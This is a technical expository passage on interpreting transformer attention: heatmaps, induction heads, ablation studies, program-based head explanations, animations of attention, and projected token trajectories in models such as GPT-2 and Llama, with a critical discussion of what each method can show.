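$$\mathrm{DepAl} = \frac{\sum \alpha_{ij}\,\mathrm{dep}(i,j)}{\sum \alpha_{ij}} \qquad\qquad \bar{D} = \frac{\sum \alpha_{ij}\,(i-j)}{\sum \alpha_{ij}}$$

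The sums run over all pairs of tokens in all sentences. dep(i, j) is 1 if the two tokens have a direct grammatical relation and 0 otherwise, so dependency alignment (DepAl) is the share of attention between such pairs. D̄ is the average distance, in tokens, that attention spans.

Alignment was highest in the middle layers, and distance was greatest in the deepest ones. The types of word that heads attended to also changed with depth. The five heads that attended most to determiners were all in the first four layers, and the five that attended most to proper nouns were all in the last three. One head in layer 9 (counting from 0) gave 43% of its attention to nouns, about twice the average of 21%.

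These averages suggest that GPT-2 analyses grammar in its middle layers, but the alignment measure can be misleading. Head 11 in layer 4 has the highest alignment in the model, at 0.42, and is also a nearly perfect previous-token head. Its weights barely vary from text to text, scoring 0.004 on Vig and Belinkov's variability scale of 0 to 1. Neighbouring tokens in their corpus have a 42% chance of being grammatically related, so a head that always attends one step back gets an alignment of 0.42 without any information about grammar.

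The same problem affects the comparison between layers. The chance that two tokens are grammatically related falls to 7% when they are five tokens apart and to 2% at ten. Across all heads, alignment correlated with distance at −0.73. Layers 2 to 4 had both the shortest distances and the highest alignment, so short range alone could explain much of the peak. Clark and colleagues avoided this problem with their offset rules. A reader of heatmaps can make a similar check by changing a sentence's words but not its length and seeing whether the bright cells move.

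A layer average also hides large differences between heads. The head with the longest average attention distance, 14.2 tokens, is in layer 5, not in the deepest layers. Its entropy is only 0.41, so it focuses on a few tokens, often distant ones. Vig and Belinkov noted that it attends to words in repeated phrases, which fits an induction head, a type that Elhage and colleagues named two years later.

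Vig and Belinkov also ranked sentences by the largest single attention weight a head produced. The top sentences showed very specific patterns in the last two layers, such as commas that attend to the place name before them, where the next word is often a country or state. However, most heads responded to several types of pattern, so a label based on the top few sentences may describe only part of what a head does.

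### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, the head makes B more likely as the next token. This takes two heads in different layers.

1. At the position of B, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to A and copies information about A into the residual stream at B.
2. At the second A, the induction head forms a query that represents A. Its key at the position of B now reflects the information that the token before B was A, so the two match, and the head attends to B.
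3. The head's OV circuit copies B and raises the probability that the model will write B next.

The score between two positions depends only on the vectors at those positions. Without the earlier head, the vector at B would hold no information about the token before it, so a standard one-layer model can't form this circuit. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the weight matrices behind such a two-layer circuit have a fairly simple structure.

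On text that repeats, the pattern is easy to see. Here is an idealised induction head on three words repeated once:

| Query ↓ / Key → | lamp | seven | river | lamp | seven | river |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **lamp** | █ | | | | | |
| **seven** | █ | | | | | |
| **river** | █ | | | | | |
| **lamp** | | █ | | | | |
| **seven** | | | █ | | | |
| **river** | | | | █ | | |

The tokens in the first three rows have no earlier copy to match, and their attention weight falls on the first token. From the fourth row on, the weight forms a line parallel to the diagonal, two cells below it. If the repeated block has n tokens, the line is n − 1 cells below the diagonal.

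Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this into a test. They generate 25 random tokens, repeat them four times and record each head's attention. The prefix-matching score is the average weight a head gives to tokens that came right after an earlier copy of the current token. Using random tokens prevents a head from scoring well by attending to words that are likely to come next in ordinary English. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compute a similar induction score with the TransformerLens software library.

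Olsson and colleagues count a head that shows a bright line on repeated text as an induction head only if it also copies, meaning that its output makes the attended token more likely. Their copying score runs from −1 to 1. In models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. These heads look the same as induction heads on a heatmap because they attend to the same place, but they make the other tokens more likely.

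The heatmap can't show how the induction head found its target either. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second method. An earlier head attends from the second A back to the first A and copies its position rather than the word, and the induction head then shifts that position forward by one. This produces the same line on the induction head's heatmap, but the earlier head has a different pattern.

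### What happens when researchers remove induction heads

Ablation provides the strongest evidence that induction heads are useful. Olsson and colleagues studied in-context learning, which they define as the improvement in a model's predictions as it processes more of a text. They measured it by comparing the prediction error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th. They then removed heads one at a time in models of one to six layers.

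Their main procedure uses the two runs from Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment. In the second run, with all attention patterns fixed, the researchers set one head's output to zero. This separates what the head adds to the output from its influence on where later heads attend. It also understates the role of previous-token heads. Removing one still leaves the induction head attending to the right place, because its pattern comes from the first run.

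In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, and removing most other heads even increased the measured amount. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" calls the evidence that induction heads are the main cause only suggestive for small models with MLPs, since an MLP can depend on a head in ways that removing a single head doesn't reveal. The paper reports no ablations on its larger models, which went up to 13 billion parameters, and relies there on correlations, including that induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time during training.

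Crosbie and Shutova (2024) later removed induction heads from two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. Removing even a small number lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, to near chance, and substantially harmed performance on natural-language tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that set the output of all induction heads to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. The artificial sequences depend on repeating patterns, though, so this result doesn't show how much induction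 heads contribute to predicting ordinary text.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried a different test, which Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. He kept the heads of a two-layer model but replaced their attention patterns with simple rules. For the previous-token head, the rule "attend to the token before" recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the head. For the induction head, a rule that attends to the first token and to exact A B … A matches recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The rules left about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained, even though the head was well understood and the model was tiny.

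### Programs that reproduce heatmaps

Writing such rules by hand for thousands of heads would take far too long, so Hayes and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write them. They recorded attention patterns on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and described each head's largest weights in a text prompt. Claude then wrote a Python function for each head that takes a sentence and returns a full attention matrix. The function may use grammar software but has no access to the internals of the model under study. After one round of corrections, the researchers had 1,664 programs, one for each head of BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B, at a total cost of about $150.

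They measured the match between a real pattern A and a program's pattern Â by intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,\hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}$$

If a program puts all the weight of the "powers" row on "Data", the smaller values add up to 0.61 and the larger ones to 1 + 0.08 + 0.22 + 0.08 = 1.38, so the IoU is 0.61 / 1.38 = 0.44. IoU is a strict measure, since the program placed 61% of the weight correctly. An IoU of 0.69 corresponds to about 82% of the weight placed correctly, and 0.79 to about 88%.

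For each head, Hayes and colleagues searched the whole library for the best-fitting program. The mean IoU was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3.2-3B. It was lower for BERT, whose heads can attend in both directions. The best programs beat three baselines, which were attention to a random token, attention to a random column and attention spread evenly across tokens. The comparison didn't include a rule that always picks the first token, which would have been much harder to beat in models that attend so much to that token.

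An appendix to the same paper gives lower means, 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama, and describes the matches for Llama-3.2-3B as generally moderate, so the apparent improvement with model size is uncertain. The best program for a head was one that the language model had written for a different head in 95.8% of cases for GPT-2 and 99.9% for TinyLlama. Programs written for the head itself had a mean IoU of only 0.46 for GPT-2 and 0.28 for TinyLlama. The method was much better at building a catalogue of common shapes than at explaining a particular head from its own heatmap.

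The researchers also had the language model sort the programs into six categories. In GPT-2, first-token programs dominate the early layers, programs based on syntax are more common in the middle layers, and programs based on wider linguistic and discourse structure appear in deeper layers. The early-layer result is hard to reconcile with Vig and Belinkov, who found that heads in GPT-2's initial layers pay little attention to the first token. The studies used different texts, which may partly explain the discrepancy, as may the way the programs were sorted. Hayes and colleagues caution that programs in the first-token category can behave differently on other tokens, and they found early heads generally harder to fit.

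### Replacing heads with programs

A program can match a heatmap without capturing anything the model's predictions depend on, so Hayes and colleagues tested the programs inside the running models. Each replaced head got its attention weights from a program but kept its own value and output matrices, so the test covers only where the head attends. They replaced heads in order of how well their programs fit, starting with the best. With 25% of heads replaced, perplexity on TinyStories rose by as little as 16% on average.

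In a control that used programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads. This shows that a wrong pattern badly damages the model's predictions, but not that the right pattern contributes to them. A head that normally attends to the first token may add almost nothing to the residual stream, and a wrong program would make it copy from ordinary words instead. The wrong-category programs are also less distinct than their name suggests, because the categories failed the paper's own check that their average patterns differ enough.

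The more informative control sets the same heads to zero. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing heads did more damage than replacing them with programs at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two did equal damage until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or zeroed. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the heads with the best-fitting programs are largely attention sinks, which can be removed with little effect on the model, and that the programs make a difference only for the heads replaced after those.

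Their results on six sets of multiple-choice questions fit this reading. The models kept their accuracy with up to 30–40% of heads replaced, which the paper presents as a sign that the programs capture almost the full function of those heads. But deleting the heads gave nearly the same accuracy until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. With 200 questions per set, the tests would also miss a drop of a few percentage points. Perplexity, a more sensitive measure, suggests that even the most readable heads contribute somewhat to prediction in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B.

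How easily a person or a program can describe a head's heatmap is thus a poor guide to how much the model depends on that head. First-token heads have the simplest heatmaps, and many can be removed with little effect. There is much stronger evidence that induction heads serve a function, but the line in their heatmaps appears only where text repeats, so a reader who looks at a single ordinary sentence could easily miss it.

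## What does an animation of attention add?

An animation shows attention patterns in sequence, and viewers tend to take it as a record of what the model did over time. Depending on the tool, "time" can mean the order in which the model writes tokens, the order of the layers in a single run, or the order of copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints.

| What advances | One frame | What differs in the next frame |
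|---|---|---|
| Generation step | a head's pattern on the text so far | the text is one token longer |
| Layer | a pattern from one layer, on a fixed text | other heads, with other learned matrices |
| Training checkpoint | a head's pattern at one checkpoint, on a fixed text | the learned matrices of this head and of the whole model |

An animation through the layers is the easiest to misread. The heads within a layer have no natural order, so head 5 in layer 3 has no special relation to head 5 in layer 4. If a tool shows the same head number at every layer, a bright cell may seem to move across the grid, although each frame comes from an unrelated head. Averaging the heads in each layer avoids this arbitrary pairing but hides the differences between them. Depth works better as a time axis for hidden states, because the residual stream carries one vector per token from layer to layer.

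### Why earlier rows stay the same

In a model with a causal mask, a new token adds one row to every grid and leaves the earlier rows unchanged. To see why, suppose a text has n tokens and the model adds token n + 1.

1. Before the first layer, the vector at position i depends only on token i and on the number i, so the new token can't affect it.
2. Suppose the vectors that enter some layer at positions 1 to n don't depend on the new token. A head computes its queries, keys and values at those positions from those vectors, so these don't depend on it either.
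3. Row i of the attention pattern uses only the scores between position i and positions 1 to i:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{i} e^{s_{ik}}} \qquad (j \le i \le n)$$

4. The head's output at position i is a weighted sum of values from positions 1 to i, and the MLP works on each position separately. The vectors that enter the next layer at positions 1 to n are therefore unchanged too, and the argument repeats up to the last layer.

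Software for running language models relies on this fact when it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and computes only one new row per head at each step.

Suppose GPT-2 continues "Data visualization empowers" with " users". The row for the last prompt token, "powers", keeps its four weights, and a row of five appears below it, so the old grid becomes the top left corner of the new one. The final heatmap of a generated text contains every attention weight from every earlier frame. The animation only reveals this fixed matrix row by row, in an order the row labels already give. A tool can add information by showing the probabilities of the candidate tokens at each step, which no attention heatmap contains.

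The timing can also mislead, because each row helps predict the token after it. If an animation highlights the "users" row when that word appears, it shows the weights the model will use to predict the next token.

The rule doesn't hold for some models and applications. BERT has no causal mask, so one extra word can change every row. Diffusion language models start from a text of blanks or noise and fill it in over several passes, usually with attention in both directions. Their whole grid can change at each pass, and an animation shows changes that the final heatmap doesn't contain. Even with a causal mask, editing token 50 can change the rows from 50 onwards, but not rows 1 to 49. If a chat program deletes the oldest messages and runs the model again on the rest, the remaining tokens lose some of their sources and usually get new position numbers, so any of their rows may change.

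Rows can also appear to change because of how a tool draws them. If the tool sets the top of the colour scale to the brightest cell in each frame, one strong new weight makes all the old cells darker. A word-level display may have to redraw "em" when "powers" arrives and the two tokens form one word. In SAVIS, the score between two sentences is a maximum over their tokens, so it can rise but never fall while the model is still writing the later sentence.

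### Accumulated attention favours early tokens

In some displays, a token gets brighter each time a later position attends to it. Its total brightness is the sum of its column in the attention matrix. This sum favors early tokens, because more positions can attend to them and early positions divide their attention among fewer tokens.

If a head spreads each token's attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens in an eight-token text, the first token receives a total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8 ≈ 2.72. The last receives only 1/8 = 0.125, about 22 times less, although the head isn't biased toward either.

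| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column sum | 2.72 | 1.72 | 1.22 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.125 |
| Queries that can see it | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Column mean | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.125 |

Dividing each sum by the number of queries that can see the token gives the column mean in the bottom row. This shrinks the bias but leaves the first token with 2.7 times as much as the last, because the short upper rows still hand out larger shares. To remove the rest, one can divide the sum by what even attention would have produced:

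$$C_j = \frac{\sum_{i=j}^{n} A_{ij}}{\sum_{i=j}^{n} 1/i}$$

For the even head, C is 1 for every token. A value of 2 means a token received twice as much attention as it would have if attention were spread evenly.

This correction can cause the opposite error in heads that favour nearby tokens. In a perfect previous-token head, tokens 2 to 7 each have a column sum of 1, but C is 0.58 for token 2 and 3.73 for token 7, so token 7 looks far more important. For such a head, the head's average weight at each distance is a better baseline than even attention.

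### Sliders, players and guided steps

*Token Attention Visualizer* is a web tool that shows attention for one generation step at a time. The user picks a model (Llama-3.2-1B by default), enters a prompt, and, once the model has finished its answer, moves a slider through the generation steps. Blue lines connect prompt tokens to generated tokens, and orange curves connect generated tokens to each other. As in BertViz, line thickness represents attention weight, and clicking a token isolates its connections. The legend describes the blue lines as attention "from input to output tokens". Information moves in that direction, but the generated token is the query position, which attends to the input tokens.

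The tool also has a threshold that removes weak connections, but a fixed threshold can be misleading as the text grows. At a threshold of 0.02, a head that spreads its attention evenly keeps all its lines at 40 tokens, where each weight is 0.025, and loses them all at 60, where each is about 0.017. As the reader moves the slider, the head would seem to switch off between those steps.

*AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) presents a web application for people without a technical background. Users can play, pause or step through an animation, skip to the next token, or jump to the end. The application animates text generation and pre-training, each in a simple version and a detailed version that shows the individual layers. The pre-training animation compares the model's predicted probabilities with the correct next token, so it explains how training works but doesn't show how an attention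 head changes between checkpoints.

AnimatedLLM plays back recorded runs of models such as Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and GPT-2 on selected prompts, so it runs in any browser, but users can't try their own text there. The recordings include the tokens and output probabilities, so they are better suited to a lesson on how a model generates text one token at a time than to a study of particular attention heads. Kasner and Dušek tried early versions with high school students at outreach events and improved the application after their feedback, but didn't formally test learning.

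Transformer Explainer animates the path of the token vectors through GPT-2. In the attention step, each matrix stays on the screen while the next one appears beside it, so the user can compare the stages without relying on memory.

Cho and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people with little knowledge of generative AI to the tool, a blog post or a video, 30 to each. Participants had up to 45 minutes to study and then took a seven-question quiz. The tool group answered 73.3% correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups (p = 0.021 for both comparisons). Its advantage on the attention questions was only marginally significant (p = 0.056).

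The video group rated their own understanding about as highly as the tool group did, but scored as low as the blog group on the quiz. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative may create an illusion of understanding. The video also contained animation, so motion alone probably doesn't explain the tool's advantage. The tool let people enter their own text, change settings and follow a step-by-step guide, and 26 of its 30 users named interactivity as one of the most helpful features. The study didn't include a version of the tool with the same controls but no motion, which would have isolated the effect of the animation.

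### Which sentences later reasoning attends to

Accumulated attention becomes more useful when the text is long. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and a reader may want to know which earlier steps the model keeps attending to. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied this in one such model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They used 20 answers to ten hard mathematics problems, and the answers averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

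For each head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences, turning the token grid into a sentence grid. They then averaged each column below the diagonal, leaving out pairs fewer than four sentences apart, to get one number per sentence for the average attention it receives from later sentences. Most heads spread their attention fairly widely, but some, which they call receiver heads, concentrate it on a few sentences. They identified these heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far above the rest.

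The heads' kurtosis scores were fairly stable from one half of the problems to the other (correlation 0.67). Receiver heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between heads, though randomly chosen heads already reached 0.45. Sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or checked earlier work received the most attention, while those that carried out a calculation received little.

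Because high attention doesn't prove influence, Bogdan and colleagues used three interventions.

In the resampling experiment, the model continued its reasoning 100 times with a given sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, writing a replacement sentence each time. The researchers discarded replacements that meant the same as the original, then compared the final answers from the two sets. Plans and expressions of doubt changed the answers most. The attention a sentence received from receiver heads weakly predicted its effect on later sentences (rank correlation 0.22, positive in 18 of 20 answers).

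**Suppression** blocks all attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, and measures how much the model's predictions change in each later sentence. The correlation between its results and those of resampling was 0.20 on average, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The model was never trained with attention blocked this way, which could distort the result.

On 32 problems, the intact model was right 64.1% of the time. Ablating 512 of its 1,920 heads reduced this to 27.7% if they were the top receiver heads, and to 37.3% if they were other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads ablated, the figures were 48.8% and 52.7%, too close to distinguish. Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than others, but the difference only became clear with over a quarter of the heads removed.

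A sentence can receive a lot of attention but have little influence on the final answer. Receiver heads attended heavily to self-checking sentences, for example, but replacing those sentences had little effect on the answer. Self-checking sentences mostly occur in the second half of the reasoning, when the answer may already be settled.

In one example, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. Resampling identified sentence 13, where the model proposes to convert the number to decimal, as the turning point. Receiver heads marked the sentences that began a new calculation or stated a key result. Suppression linked the doubt in sentence 12 to the conflicting result in sentence 43, and that result to the question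 in sentence 65 of why the two answers differ. An animation of the raw weights would have shown thousands of rows without identifying any of these sentences or the links between them.

Position affects these scores in both ways described above. As Bogdan and colleagues point out, later sentences face more competition for attention, which lowers their scores, but are also closer to the sentences that follow them, which raises their scores. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. The researchers found no sign that position invalidated their findings, but their only correction for it was to leave out neighbouring sentences.

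### One number per generation step

A line chart can also show how attention changes while a model writes. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, wanted to detect statements in a summary or an answer that the source text doesn't support. They suspected that these appear when the model attends more to its own recent words than to the source. For each head and each step t, they computed the lookback ratio:

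$$\mathrm{LR}_t = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{context}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{context}} + \bar{A}_{\text{new}}}$$

Here the two terms are the average attention weight per source token and per newly written token. Because they are averages, attention spread evenly over all tokens gives a ratio of 0.5, however long the two parts are. Suppose 60% of a head's attention goes to a source of 100 tokens and 40% to 20 new tokens. The averages are 0.006 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.23, even though most of the attention is on the source.

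A simple classifier took as input every head's ratio, averaged over a stretch of text. The table gives results for a classifier trained on question answering with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and for a similar classifier that used hidden states from layer 28. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Test | Lookback ratios | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, marked passages | 91.2 | 91.4 |
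| Summaries, marked passages | 85.3 | 83.6 |
| Same task, 8-token windows | 87.1 | 97.3 |
| Summaries, 8-token windows | 66.1 | 57.7 |

Lookback ratios transferred better to a new task, but neither method was very accurate in the most realistic setting, where the task is new and nobody has marked the passages in advance. The ratios still helped when Chuang and colleagues used them to choose between possible continuations of a summary. The model wrote eight candidates of eight tokens each, the program kept the one with the best score, and these steps repeated until the summary was complete. The share of correct summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6% on a test set of 1,000 news articles. Because this procedure selects text without altering any attention weights, it doesn't show that attending to the source makes a statement correct.

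Researchers still use these features. *LEMON* (2026), which uses attention maps to detect misbehaviour in new models, restates the method and takes the row at the position before the token in question.

### Heads that form during training

In an animation across checkpoints, any cell can change from frame to frame, unlike in one across generation steps. The best-known example is the formation of induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. As such a head forms, its heatmap on repeated text gains a line parallel to the diagonal that was absent at an early checkpoint.

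Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly. In models with at least two layers, they appeared after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. During the same period, measured in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. The average prediction error also had a visible bump. One-layer models, which can't form standard induction heads, showed neither change.

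In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the model was better after the window at completing "Dursleys", a name it had already seen several times. But it became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A head that copies what followed the same word earlier in the text would produce both changes.

Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key with the previous token's key, which gives an induction head the information it would otherwise need from an earlier layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and larger models developed it sooner. This makes it more likely that induction heads cause in-context learning, especially in small models.

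*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained two-layer models to choose the right label from examples in the context. The prediction error dropped suddenly when induction heads formed in the second layer. Earlier in training, first-layer heads had contributed directly to the output, but by the end, cutting that direct path lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. Muşat and colleagues found that, in a simplified task and architecture, the training time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length would take about four times as much training.

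These results also show that the choice of frames can mislead. In a large model, the window covers perhaps 1–2% of training, so an animation with 100 evenly spaced frames would show it in one or two. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for their large models and say that this weakens their evidence that the changes coincide. Software that blends frames would worsen the problem by drawing intermediate patterns that no checkpoint produced.

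### Motion compared with still panels

Tversky, Morrison and Betrancourt (2002), in *Animation*, reviewed studies comparing animated and static graphics for teaching how complex systems work. Where animation seemed to help, the animated version usually contained more information or let learners interact with it. The study of Transformer Explainer likewise doesn't separate the effect of animation from that of interactivity. Tversky and colleagues also argue that animations are often too complex or too fast to follow, and that people tend to think of continuous events as separate steps. Text generation already consists of separate steps, which favours a slider or a step button over continuous playback.

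*Effectiveness of Animation in Trend Visualization* (Robertson, Fernandez and colleagues, 2008) made a more direct comparison, using United Nations data on 18 or 80 countries over 25 years. Each country was a bubble in a scatterplot. One version moved the bubbles for ten seconds, another drew all their paths in one plot, and a third gave each country a small panel with its own path. When a presenter explained the data, animation was the fastest and participants enjoyed it, but they made many errors. When participants explored the data themselves, they could pause the animation and drag a time slider. Even so, both static versions were significantly faster than animation, and the small panels were also more accurate.

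Studies disagree about whether animation works better than still pictures. Robertson and colleagues cite an experiment by Griffin and colleagues in which people were faster and more accurate with animated maps than with a row of still maps. But *Animation, Small Multiples, and the Effect of Mental Map Preservation* (2011) found that people were faster overall with still panels when studying networks that change over time. The University of Washington lecture *CSE442 Animation* describes a study in which animated transitions between two charts helped people estimate how values had changed. Transformer Explainer mainly uses motion for transitions like these, to keep users oriented as they move between views.

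The experiments didn't involve attention heatmaps, so their results may not carry over exactly, but they suggest caution about what to put in the still panels. In the test with countries, the panels that did best each showed one country's whole history, whereas the still maps that did worse than animation each showed one moment. A row of heatmaps from successive checkpoints resembles those maps, because the reader has to find the same cell in each picture. Olsson and colleagues instead plotted each head's induction score as a line over training time. The sudden rise is visible at once, and the reader can then open the heatmaps from just before and after it.

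## What does a token trajectory follow?

A token trajectory follows the hidden state at one position as it passes through the layers. In GPT-2 small, this is a series of 13 vectors of 768 numbers each, one from before the first layer and one from after each of the 12 layers. The trajectory shows how the vector changes as each layer's heads and MLP add their outputs. An attention heatmap shows which positions a head drew information from, but doesn't include the hidden states.

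Each layer changes the state by addition:

$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + \delta_{\text{att}}^{(l)} + \delta_{\text{MLP}}^{(l)}$$

Here δ_att is the combined output of the layer's heads and δ_MLP is the output of its MLP. A heatmap gives partial information about δ_att and none about δ_MLP. A trajectory includes both, but it doesn't show which head or earlier token caused a change, so several tools combine heatmaps with trajectories.

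A token trajectory follows a position in the text rather than a word. At "powers" in "Data visualization empowers", the path starts from the vector for "powers" and ends at a state from which the model predicts the next token, perhaps " users". Part of the movement is this switch from the token just read to the one that comes next, so a long path doesn't necessarily mean that the model changed its interpretation of "powers".

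Nobody can look at 768-dimensional vectors directly, but a tool can either project them onto a plane or decode each one into words from the vocabulary.

### What survives projection

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most and keeps the first two. If u₁ and u₂ are these directions and μ is the mean of all the vectors, a state x appears at the point (u₁·(x − μ), u₂·(x − μ)). This projection is linear, so a straight path stays straight, and a layer's arrow is still the sum of its attention arrow and its MLP arrow. The distance between two states in the plot is never greater than the distance between the original vectors.

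Suppose two tokens have three-dimensional states at three successive layers:

| Layer | Token A | Token B | True distance | Distance in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 10, 6) | 11.7 | 10 |
| 1 | (5, 5, 0) | (5, 5, 6) | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | (10, 10, 0) | (10, 0, 6) | 11.7 | 10 |

The first two coordinates each have a variance of 16.7 and the last has 9, so PCA drops the last one. The picture keeps 79% of the total variance, but it shows the two paths crossing at layer 1, where the tokens' states are actually 6 apart. That is almost as far as either token moves in one layer (7.1).

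The other common method, t-SNE, tries to keep neighbours together. It converts the distances between the original vectors into probabilities p_ij that two points are neighbours, computes similar probabilities q_ij from the distances on the plane, and moves the points to reduce

$$\sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij}\,\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Placing two true neighbours far apart adds a lot to the sum, so the method usually preserves small groups. It has no similar guarantee for the length or direction of a step. Rotating or mirroring the whole layout leaves the sum unchanged, since q_ij depends only on distances. A different random start or a few extra points can also produce a different layout.

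| In the picture | With PCA | With t-SNE |
|---|---|---|
| Two points are far apart | the states are at least that far apart | they may be closer than they look |
| Two points are close | they may differ in a dropped direction | they are often neighbours, but not always |
| A path bends | the real path bends | the layout may have caused the bend |
| Two paths cross | the states may never meet | the states may never meet |
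| One step is longer than another | the real order may be the reverse | the real order may be the reverse |

Both methods can also emphasise differences that have little effect on the output. Before predicting a token, the model rescales the final state to a standard size, so two final states that point the same way but differ in length give the same prediction. Yet they can appear far apart on the plane.

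Projected paths can still reveal groups. Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, treated depth as continuous time and studied when token vectors approach each other. They proved that, under certain conditions on the query, key and value matrices, all vectors shrink towards zero. In simulations that broke these conditions, the vectors tended to grow without limit and form a few groups, each moving in its own direction. The theory leaves out the MLPs and normalisation and uses the same matrices at every layer. But the projected paths still formed such groups in the later layers of a 24-layer language model, with matrices constrained to fit the theory, after the researchers restored the MLPs and normalisation.

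### Semantic Pathway, step by step

Singh and Mueller (2025), in *Semantic Pathway*, combine projected paths with attention in an interactive tool for GPT-2. It works as follows.

1. GPT-2 generates a text, and the user clicks on one of the generated tokens.
2. The left panel lists earlier tokens, with larger type for those that have a higher influence score. The user picks one to see its path.
3. The tool places the token's hidden states on a plane with t-SNE and joins them in layer order. It shows only a subset of the layers, chosen by how much the state changes.
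4. As optional labels, it finds the vocabulary tokens whose input vectors have the highest cosine similarity to each state.
5. When the user selects a layer, red arcs run from earlier tokens to the chosen one. Their thickness represents attention weight, averaged over the 12 heads.
6. A radial plot at the end shows the predicted token and its main alternatives, with their probabilities.

For a generated token g, the influence score of an earlier token i averages the attention weights over the H heads of each layer and adds up the results over the L layers:

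$$\mathrm{Influence}(i) = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(l,h)}_{g,i}$$

For GPT-2 small, the scores of all tokens, including g itself, sum to 12. Vig and Belinkov measured an average share of 57% for the first token, which corresponds to a score of about 6.8 and leaves 5.2 for all the others. The first token would get a high score in almost any text, whatever the word was, though Singh and Mueller describe it as a lasting influence and a "contextual anchor".

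Averaging over heads also hides the differences between them. Taken literally, the formula uses the wrong row to explain why the model wrote g, because the row for g helps predict the token after it.

Singh and Mueller report that states change gradually in the early layers, drift more from the middle layers onward, and turn sharply or collapse inwards at the end. This order is plausible, but t-SNE is a poor tool for comparing step lengths, and they advise readers to interpret distances and paths only qualitatively. The final turn could also arise because some software libraries store the last state after the model's final normalisation and the other states before it, so the last point would differ from the rest in scale.

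In the middle layers, the nearest tokens were often function words such as "of" and "in". At the last layer they were erratic, for example "SPONSORED" or "Reviewer", and the tool turns the labels off there. Singh and Mueller suggest that final states have moved into an output space where the input vectors are no longer informative. But GPT-2 uses the same matrix to convert tokens into vectors and to predict tokens. The problem may be cosine similarity, which ignores the length of each token's vector, even though the model's scores depend on it.

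They also note that they had not evaluated the tool on deeper or instruction-tuned models, that long texts clutter the display, and that the influence score is a heuristic that may not reflect what caused the output.

### Can an earlier token's path change?

One of Singh and Mueller's observations conflicts with how GPT-2 works. They write that "prior tokens shift subtly as the context grows" because the model recomputes the hidden states at each generation step. Their example shows two diverging paths for the word "of", one for the output "water" and one for the output "for", and in the caption they also attribute the divergence to recomputation.

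But under a causal mask, all 13 vectors at "of" depend only on the text up to and including that word, so something other than the text after it must have separated the two paths.

The most likely cause is that the two paths were projected separately. Singh and Mueller don't say whether they share one t-SNE fit. If the tool runs t-SNE again for each output, the second run includes extra points and may start from different random positions, so it can put identical vectors in different places. In a shared fit, the two copies of each state would be each other's nearest neighbours and should land almost on top of each other.

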